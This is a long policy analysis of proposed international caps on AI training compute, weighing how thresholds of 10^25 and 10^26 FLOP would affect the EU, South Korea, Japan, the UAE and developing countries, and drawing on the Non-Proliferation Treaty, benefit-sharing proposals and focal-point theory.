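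The European Union is planning seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Each would be about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The European Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors. It says it wants to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, though the chips would be American and only about €1 billion is committed so far (Alina Maria Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The Commission wants the sites working by mid-2028 (Andrei Stan 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*).

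France's Mistral is the EU's best-known model developer. One outside estimate put its Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places all of Mistral's models below 10^26 FLOP.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious building plans for its size. In May 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest outside the United States. The first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. After Iranian missiles and drones damaged data centres in the country in March, officials began planning to spread the later phases over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan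 after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE's own models are small compared with these plans. Falcon-180B, from 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the formula above, although Emirati developers may have trained something larger since.

### How large a model could each programme train?

The table estimates the compute available for a single 90-day training run. It assumes that a Rubin chip does the work of four H100s, that the gigafactories use chips of the same class, and that all chips run at 50% utilisation. For the UAE, it converts power into chips at the same ratio as for OpenAI's data centres. The last column gives the run a third of the chips, which is probably closer to what a programme would plan, because developers also need chips for experiments and serving customers.

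| Programme | H100-equivalents | Run on all the chips (FLOP) | Run on a third of the chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's frontier project | 40,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Japan's Noetra | 110,000 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| One EU gigafactory | 400,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| First 200 megawatts in the UAE | 180,000 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |

None of the four seems to have trained a model above 10^26 yet, so a cap at 10^26 or 10^27 would bind none of them today. The next table gives the other cases. These are inferences from capacity and past models, and no government has confirmed them.

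| State | 10^25 today | 10^25 in late 2028 | 10^26 in late 2028 | 10^27 in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, mainly France | Probably binds | Binds | Binds if a gigafactory opens on time | Unlikely to bind |
| South Korea | Just misses | Binds | Close to the line | Does not bind |
| Japan | Does not bind | Probably binds | May bind | Does not bind |
| UAE | Does not bind | Probably binds | Binds only if it trains very large models of its own | Unlikely to bind |

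Where South Korea stands relative to a 10^26 FLOP threshold depends on how many chips the companies contribute. If they contribute as many as the government, a third of the combined cluster could perform almost exactly 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

The UAE is the hardest to place because its training plans are hard to infer from its capacity. Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle, one of the partners, said the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. This would involve running other companies' models, which a cap on training would not restrict.

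The EU's figure may also be too high. Mistral has no guaranteed claim on a gigafactory, and Brookings notes that member states still compete over where to put the computers and whose company should lead. Seven sites shared among many users might never host a training run as large as the one in the table.

### What have these governments said about thresholds?

Fast followers have said nothing about what number a treaty threshold should use, and little about numerical thresholds in general. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that 17 define general-purpose AI. Of those 17, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models a rule covers. The other 15, including Japan, India and the UAE, rely on written descriptions of the technology or of what it produces.

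The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute estimate for Mistral Large 2 is right, that threshold covers a model from Europe's leading AI developer, so the EU has not simply set it too high to affect its own companies. But exceeding the threshold only brings duties to assess and reduce risks, so it is poor evidence that the EU would accept a cap at the same level.

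Officials' remarks about their programmes suggest that fast followers would want a higher cap. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, called access to computing on the scale of the gigafactories "a strategic necessity for Europe". South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that the government had debated whether to aim for a mid-tier model or one that could compete with the best in the world, and had chosen the second. Both were defending large budgets, so they had no reason to talk about limits. They might speak differently in negotiations that also restricted the United States and China.

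### Room to build, or restraint on the leaders?

A high cap gives a follower more freedom, while a low one increases its relative strength. In the payoff example, with the original weights, each tenfold reduction in the cap raises the follower's payoff by 0.7 while the cap is above the follower's own plans, and lowers it by 0.3 once the cap is below them.

This gives a rule for choosing between caps of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The two caps are equally good for a follower whose largest planned run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A follower with smaller plans prefers 10^25, and one with larger plans prefers 10^26. The leader's plans don't affect this choice as long as both caps would constrain the leader.

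South Korea's largest models used well under 5 × 10^25 FLOP in training, so on today's figures a cap of 10^25 would suit it best. Its new project could bring it to about 5 × 10^25, and within two years it might not care whether the cap was 10^25 or 10^26. Japan would prefer 10^26 if Noetra used a third of its cluster's chips for one training run. A government that expects its programme to succeed has reason to ask for the higher cap before it needs it.

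The weights assume that a follower benefits when the leader falls back. This may be wrong for Japan and South Korea, which depend on the United States for their defence. If they don't mind the American lead, so that g is zero, the point of indifference drops to 2 × 10^25 and they switch to the higher cap sooner.

Where a programme wants the line also depends on whether its goal is relative or absolute. South Korea's 95% target is relative, so a low cap would make it easier to reach by slowing the models it is measured against. Noetra needs robots that work reliably in a factory, and slower progress by Californian developers would not help with that.

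A low threshold also makes a place on the licensing body more valuable. With a threshold of 10^27, the body would review few models. At 10^25, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies more than a hundred by the end of 2028, and a member would have a say over many of the most important ones. But the follower's own models would need approval too.

A fast follower might not get a seat on the treaty's council. Scher and colleagues expect that their two-member council may later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they also want few members so that it can act quickly. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI chips, would have strong claims to a seat. The UAE has money and electricity but no comparable control over the supply chain, so it might prefer a council with elected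 seats, as in the annotated draft treaty.

### States that build, adapt or rent

Some governments do not want to train a frontier model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* describes four strategies they can follow: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. The strategy a government chooses affects how much it cares about the threshold and whether it wants it higher or lower.

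A state that rents access to American models would lose out if those models improved more slowly. The payoff formula can represent this with a negative g. If the state loses 0.4 from each tenfold cut in the leader's run, rather than gaining 0.4, the 0.3 it gains in safety still leaves it 0.1 worse off, so it prefers no cap. A renter that fears catastrophe more would still accept a cap, so its view of the danger matters more than its distance from the frontier.

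The UAE comes close to the aligned strategy, which Chatham House describes as committing to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access. It promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, and received access to advanced chips in return. The head of G42, the Emirati company leading the campus, now presents AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Such a business needs chips and good models to run on them. It could survive a training cap at 10^25 fairly comfortably, but not a treaty that limited new data centres.

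Other states could adapt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers, roughly the influential countries other than the United States and China, can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to government and industry. Chinese companies give away models close to the frontier, which weakens the commercial case for a country to spend billions on building its own.

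For those adapting existing models, how a treaty counts compute may matter more than the size of the cap. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a company wants to adapt a model that took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a treaty that counts only pre-training would allow unlimited further training. Under Aguirre's broader definition, the company would have 5 × 10^23 FLOP left. A low cap also reduces the supply of strong models to adapt, although a cap of 10^25 FLOP would still have allowed DeepSeek-R1.

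Renting American AI became less attractive in June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The episode was short, but it showed every country that relies on American AI how quickly it could lose access. Governments that drew this lesson would want a threshold high enough to keep open the option of building their own models.

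### Coalitions of middle powers

Some researchers want these countries to jointly press the two leaders for limits. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that would start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. Countries that continued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

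One argument is that a middle power's alternative to joining the treaty is a "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with a superpower and hopes to keep its sovereignty after that superpower wins. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, until even the superpowers had reason to sign.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. By rough arithmetic, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UAE together produce about 23% of world output but have only about 8% of the population. Adding India would raise their share of the population to about a quarter. India could therefore determine whether the agreement takes effect, even though it is not the closest of these countries to the AI frontier.

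Members would also have to limit themselves. The proposal suggests combining its plan with a verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement, which caps training at 10^24 FLOP. By the estimates above, South Korea and France have already trained models that exceed this cap. They would have to give up their national programmes before they knew whether the superpowers would ever join.

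Under other proposals, states would pool resources to build models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies could develop frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. By comparison, the EU hopes to raise about $34 billion for its gigafactories, and South Korea's public investment is $3.5 billion. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replied that setting such a high requirement risks becoming an argument for doing nothing. Members of such a group would want a cap well above today's models, at least until they had finished their own.

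NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* points to CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for a treaty-backed consortium whose members share infrastructure and oversight. Those members could want a low cap on national projects and an exemption for their shared laboratory. Miotti's 2023 proposal would have done this by reserving the largest models for one multinational institution.

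### Do they have enough leverage?

All four programmes in this section rely on American technology, mostly Nvidia's chips. Washington could respond to a coalition by attaching conditions to chip sales or cloud contracts, or by using its military alliances to discourage members, as Brookings expects it might. It could also offer individual countries separate deals, giving each a reason to leave before the others did. The UAE has already accepted terms of this kind.

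The United States seems to be discouraging rival groupings in advance. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI. According to Brookings, the letter would tell governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. A coalition for limiting AI could easily fit that description, though Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

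Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that middle powers cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks they should focus on how people use AI within their borders. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he also warns that most countries will never have frontier AI and should worry about that more than they do.

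American AI companies also depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese semiconductor materials and Korean memory. A country that withheld these would slow the supply of new chips everywhere, which might restrain the leaders more effectively than a vote in a council. But it would also cut off the chips for its own national programme and lose export income. Brookings advises against using these exports to apply pressure because that would cause a confrontation.

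The coalition's proposers accept that their plan depends on timing, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may decide it is worth even complete economic isolation. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier Chatham House argument that serious global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. If both arguments are right, middle powers would need to build their coalition early, while economic pressure could still work, but might not find enough members until after such a crisis.

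## Would a threshold keep states far behind dependent?

Most governments have no AI programme comparable to South Korea's or the UAE's, and even a cap at 10^24 FLOP would probably not stop anything they plan to train this year. They may still have reason to object, because a limit that doesn't restrict them now could later determine who may build advanced AI and who has to buy it.

### The case against a threshold

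A threshold could keep lagging states dependent if it takes effect while a handful of companies in two countries train nearly all the strongest models. If training above the threshold requires a licence, those companies already have the staff and records to get through a review, while a first-time developer in Nairobi or Dhaka would need approval from a body that the leading states designed. If the threshold is a cap, nobody may train above it, but the leaders keep their chips, methods and customers. Either way, other countries would go on renting models from suppliers who can raise the price or withdraw access, as Anthropic had to withdraw access to two of its models in June 2026. After ten years, a country might have neither the engineers nor the legal right to build its own models.

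No government seems to have made this argument about a compute threshold, but several came close at the UN in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, telling the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a few actors set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could become a way to exclude countries from the technology. Dar wanted people to control how fast AI's capabilities grow and did not oppose limits, but he objected that these decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

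Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the same meeting that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Reuters via Dunya News, 2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister asked for Africa to have a stake in writing them.

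Others objected to restrictions more broadly. Nigeria's vice-president said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control over AI gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". These governments would not vote as a bloc. Barbados might accept a strict threshold that it had helped to set, while Argentina would probably reject one regardless of who set it.

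### Where the computing power is

Computing power is spread very unevenly. An Oxford University analysis cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* found that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none. Africa and South America have almost no such centres. Lacina Koné, who heads the African policy group Smart Africa, called this "a computing divide at the heart of the AI revolution" (quoted in Futurism's *Artificial Inequality*).

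The World Bank found that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the capacity, in megawatts, of data centres that rent space to outside customers. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. These centres do all kinds of computing, so the figures probably understate the gap in AI. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading high-performance computers, though they have 48% of the world's people.

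Counting sites can make the distribution look more even than it is. In the Oxford data, the EU has 28 advanced centres, the United States 26 and China 22. But the Carnegie Endowment reported in June 2026 that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters had been in the United States a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless American sites are much larger or the studies define a cluster differently. The gap is widest for training. Dror Poleg calculated from Epoch AI's database of notable models, updated in August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

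Having a data centre on its soil may not give a country much control. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the ITU report. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, concludes that hosting a data centre does not give a state control of it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that real autonomy depends on who owns and supplies the equipment. It also describes a world divided into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity for either.

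### The nuclear bargain

The main precedent for a treaty that treats states differently depending on when they acquired a technology is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China had first tested a bomb just over two years before the cut-off. Every other country that joined had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

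In return, Article IV of the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange it as fully as possible. Article VI also commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first device in 1974, seven years too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could have joined only by giving up nuclear weapons. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, a Foreign Affairs essay published a few months after India's tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, asked why nuclear deterrence should be acceptable for the five recognised powers and not for India. He also objected to the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, which he thought made the division permanent. India's foreign minister made a similar argument about AI at the UN in 2026,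 defending "the right of each nation" to develop its own models.

Unlike the NPT, an AI cap would forbid the same training runs to every state, including the leaders. A treaty would resemble the NPT more closely if it gave some states special powers. The annotated draft treaty described earlier, for example, reserves five of its council's 15 seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Exceptions to the cap need two-thirds of the votes, or ten. If the five voted together, they would need the support of one elected member to block an exception and five to grant one.

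### Did the superpowers collude?

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) describes the NPT as part bargain and part cartel. The superpowers had seen how the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances, and they worked together to stop it. They could force a few reluctant states to comply, but forcing everyone would have been too great a burden, so they needed most states to accept the bargain willingly. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

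Historians have questioned parts of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the superpowers' need to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other.

Another reviewer, Hal Brands, points out that the weaker states gained something, because a country could more easily give up nuclear weapons if it expected the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting them. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, likewise starts from many local rivalries, and argues that the superpowers could combine a general treaty with separate threats and bribes. A cap on AI would offer less reassurance about neighbours. Kenya has little reason to fear that a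 neighbour will train a frontier model, though India and Pakistan might value a limit on each other.

### Did the nuclear powers keep their promises?

The record on technology is mixed. The superpowers began sharing nuclear technology with allies in the 1950s and then created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to put safeguards on such help, as Brown University's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) recounts. They did this a decade before the NPT, so not all the sharing that followed can be attributed to the treaty. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules. In 2008 the group exempted India from its central restriction, so a country that had refused the NPT's bargain kept its weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear trade.

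The nuclear powers have kept the disarmament promise only in part. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile kept growing after 1968, reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000. Most of that fall came with the end of the Cold War, and none of the five has given up its weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia.

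Most members have stayed in the treaty anyway. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to self-interest, since countries feel safer with the treaty than without it. If that is right, a lopsided treaty can last even when its strongest members do not fully meet their obligations. But states far behind could also conclude that they should demand that the treaty itself restrain the leaders, as a binding cap would, because a promise to negotiate later is hard to enforce.

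### Would a high threshold leave enough room?

Defenders of a threshold can reply that it would not restrict ordinary development. In the earlier example, a cap at 10^26 would first bind the state far behind after five years, and one at 10^27 after six. Many useful systems for hospitals, farms or schools need far less compute. In a separate analysis of which countries will gain most, the Council on Foreign Relations argues that countries can also grow faster without building frontier models. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. Hardly any countries in the region are likely to train a frontier model in that time.

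This works well for high thresholds and badly for low ones, because a cap at 10^24 would bind the same state after one year. If the cap stayed fixed at 10^25 and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after a little over two years a latecomer could legally build a model as capable as one that took ten times as much compute when the treaty began. If negotiators instead kept lowering the cap to hold capability constant, as Barnett thinks they would have to, latecomers could never legally build what the leaders already had.

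### Shared harm and the price of chips

States far behind would also suffer from a disaster that began elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a shared international laboratory, argues that developing countries are likely to suffer some of the worst damage and that they struggle to control powerful foreign companies on their own.

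If so, these states should want some limit, but that does not mean others should set it for them. Dar started from the same premise, that everyone bears the risk, and concluded that everyone should share in the decision. The argument will not persuade a government that doubts the danger, as Nigeria's seems to.

A third reply is that dependency comes mainly from a lack of chips and money, which a treaty would not change. The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Bangladesh could not match that spending even without a treaty. The World Bank says compute is highly tradable, so a country can rent computing power it cannot build itself, but the United States supplies an estimated 87% of cloud computing exports.

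This is largely right as a description of the present. It is less convincing about the future, because a legal limit could remain after chips become cheap enough for poorer countries to buy. Governments might also enforce the treaty by restricting chip sales, which would make the treaty a cause of the shortage.

### Why the bargain needs these states

The United States and China could agree on a cap on their own, but they would need other countries' cooperation once developers could move elsewhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worries about a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with weak rules as a tax haven attracts money.

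How easily a country could become one depends on the threshold. The table assumes 90 days of training on H100 chips at 50% utilisation, and uses MIRI's estimate that 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the cap in 90 days | Approximate cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 260 | $1 million |
| 10^25 | 2,600 | $10 million |
| 10^26 | 26,000 | $100 million |
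| 10^27 | 260,000 | $1 billion |

States far behind have more bargaining power when the threshold is low, because the treaty then depends on nearly all of them cooperating. Few countries could host a run that exceeded a cap of 10^27, and outsiders would probably notice the building. If the cap were 10^24, almost any country with reliable electricity could host a forbidden run, using a cluster far smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can usually detect.

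Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. An international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed the check. Only a few governments would have to take part at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. The restrictions would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so ordinary computing would continue as before. Stockpiling is difficult because developers need new chips every few years to stay competitive.

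He concedes that critics could say the plan, like the NPT, creates an "unfair divide". He answers that American export controls already restrict chips, while his agreement would give countries a way to qualify for them. That helps a country the controls already restrict, but one that can buy freely today would face a new condition and get nothing in return. His plan is also best suited to large training runs. Smugglers who have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China could presumably deliver 260 chips to a haven.

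The treaty's supporters would also want votes and legitimacy. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations raised AI there in 2026, up from five in 2022. The IAEA has 178 member states, and Belfield considers its intrusive inspections widely respected. If Coe and Vaynman are right that coercion is practical only when most states comply willingly, then consent from countries with no frontier models would make it easier to enforce a treaty against the few that refused. Congo and South Africa also tied their demands to the minerals that AI hardware requires, although neither threatened to withhold them.

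### Sharing AI's benefits

Supporters of a treaty could try to win these states over by offering them a share of AI's benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) set out three ways to do this in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Leading states could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training. They could also provide access to finished models or pass on some of the money AI makes, for instance through a global development fund.

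Access to a finished model could help a health ministry within weeks but would leave it relying on the supplier. Chips and training could eventually produce a domestic industry, so a leading state might hesitate to provide them. Money lets the recipient decide what to buy, but a government that spends it on foreign AI services still depends on foreign suppliers.

Dennis and colleagues suggest making some benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the "Atoms for Peace" programme combined civilian nuclear help with controls. Scholefield and colleagues found similar ideas in earlier treaty proposals. They also found a scheme that would penalise uncertified countries by requiring certified ones to restrict trade with them in AI products.

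The payoff formula gives a rough estimate of the incentive a state might need. A state that rents American models, as in the earlier example, loses a net 0.1 from each tenfold cut in the size of the leader's training run. A cap at 10^25 lowers its payoff by about 0.15, so shared benefits worth more than that would make the treaty attractive. A state that gains from the leader's restraint would need no incentive, though it might still ask for one.

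Conditional help can deepen the dependency it is supposed to reduce. A supplier might require the recipient to use only the supplier's cloud services, or forbid it to develop competing models. If a country builds its public services around promised access and the supplier then withdraws that access, the country could be worse off than if it had never accepted the help. Dennis and colleagues therefore want ways to hold suppliers to their commitments. They also warn that some kinds of sharing could spread dangerous abilities, or help a lagging state enough to tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

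They recommend starting with less risky help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals. Little of this was in place by the end of 2025, when *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) found that AI governance still lacked systematic ways to share benefits.

### What China and the UN offered in 2026

China made its offer in July 2026, when it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, writes that Beijing presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan is a founding member, and Dar praised the organisation in the speech where he warned against gatekeeping. China attacked the 1963 test ban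 as a way to protect a monopoly, and it is now recruiting partners who fear the same about AI.

China's help to poorer countries has limits. Its companies give away strong models, which those countries can adapt without asking permission, but China is short of advanced chips and has few to spare. It also benefits from the complaint about denied technology, since Xi wanted Washington to loosen its chip controls.

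The UN has mainly offered states far behind a say in discussions of AI governance. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026 and has scheduled the second for New York in May 2027. Congo's prime minister backed the dialogue and a proposed fund to help countries build AI capacity. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres wants developing countries to have an equal say and proposed a shared framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. At the same meeting, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, so a UN body would be unlikely to win American consent to a threshold soon.

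Neither offer appears to require a country to accept a limit on training. A government can join China's organisation and attend the UN dialogue without giving up any options, which makes both attractive but does little to win support for a treaty. Using such offers to win that support would mean withholding something from countries that refused, and Pakistan's statements suggest it would object.

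## Why do 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP keep returning as candidate thresholds?

Treaty negotiators would probably begin with 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which lawmakers already use. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, while California, New York and South Korea use 10^26. Nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous at either level. Both figures date from late 2023, when officials in Washington and Brussels wanted a simple way to pick out the most advanced models.

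### How the two figures became law

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. As Heim and Koessler explain, companies also had to report how they protected these models and the results of their safety tests. The order gave no reason for the number and allowed the Commerce Department to change it. No known model had crossed the threshold at the time. It was roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* lists Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the people who recommended 10^26.

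EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 and wanted the threshold to cover existing models. The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, though a developer can try to show otherwise. The European Commission expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No publicly known European model had used that much training compute. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models a few weeks earlier, partly out of concern for their own start-ups, so they probably found it easier to accept a threshold those start-ups had not reached.

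President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but other rules had already copied its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Rule used it to define "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning note. California's legislature included it in a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and again in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which he signed in 2025. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to 机器之心.

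| Law or rule | Figure (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Developers report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Export controls on the model itself | Never enforced, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
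| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers publish safety information, with more duties for large companies | In force, definitions under review |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers have safety and reporting duties | Enacted |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Developers assess and manage risks | In force since January 2026 |

None of these figures is a cap, and none requires a developer to get a licence before training. They trigger paperwork, testing and disclosure.

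Chinese law does not appear to use either figure. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that makes training compute one of the criteria for "critical AI", which would need stricter safety and security measures. But legal scholars wrote that draft, and the Chinese government is not committed to it. Chinese negotiators would therefore have no domestic threshold to defend, and could present both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as Western inventions.

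California's 10^26 FLOP threshold may not last. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this (California Department of Technology, *transparency in frontier ai act*). Compute thresholds meet these criteria better than measures of capability do, but 10^26 meets them no better than any other amount of compute.

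### Round numbers as meeting places

Two sides can agree on a number already in law because each expects the other to settle on it. The economist Thomas Schelling described such outcomes, now called focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked 42 people to choose heads or tails and try to match a partner they could not talk to, and 36 chose heads. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Each person could expect the other to think of noon, even though it is no better than 11.40 as a time to meet.

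Schelling thought that focal points matter even when the parties can talk. A car salesman who works out a lowest possible price of $2,507.63 will have trouble defending the last $7.63. Similarly, a government that proposed a threshold of 2.7 × 10^25 would have to explain why it did not choose 2 or 3 × 10^25. If it gave way once, its partners might expect it to give way again. A government that insists on 10^25 can at least say that the EU already uses it.

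Rounding thresholds to powers of ten matters because neighbouring powers differ tenfold. In the earlier payoff example, the near rival plans a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the fast follower plans one of 2 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would cover neither run and one of 10^25 would cover both, so using only powers of ten rules out any threshold that would cover one run but not the other.

Focal points cannot explain which of the two numbers states would choose. Three of the four treaty proposals compared in the first section use 10^25 somewhere and none uses 10^26, which is common only in national law. The numbers also recur because legislators save work by copying definitions and companies lobby for the same rules everywhere. Ziosi (2026) observes in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California must in turn take account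 of "widely accepted national and international standards" when it reviews its definitions, so a number could become standard mostly because each government sees the others using it.

### Does the first offer shift the settlement?

Anchoring is a bias in which people tend to make estimates too close to a number they have just seen, even when that number carries little information. It does not depend on what they expect anyone else to choose, so 10^26 could anchor an official who is estimating how much compute is dangerous and has nobody to coordinate with.

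The two mechanisms also predict different settlements. If negotiators treat 10^25 FLOP as a focal point, they should agree on exactly that number. If it only anchors them, they might agree on 2 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 because they started from 10^25 and moved too little.

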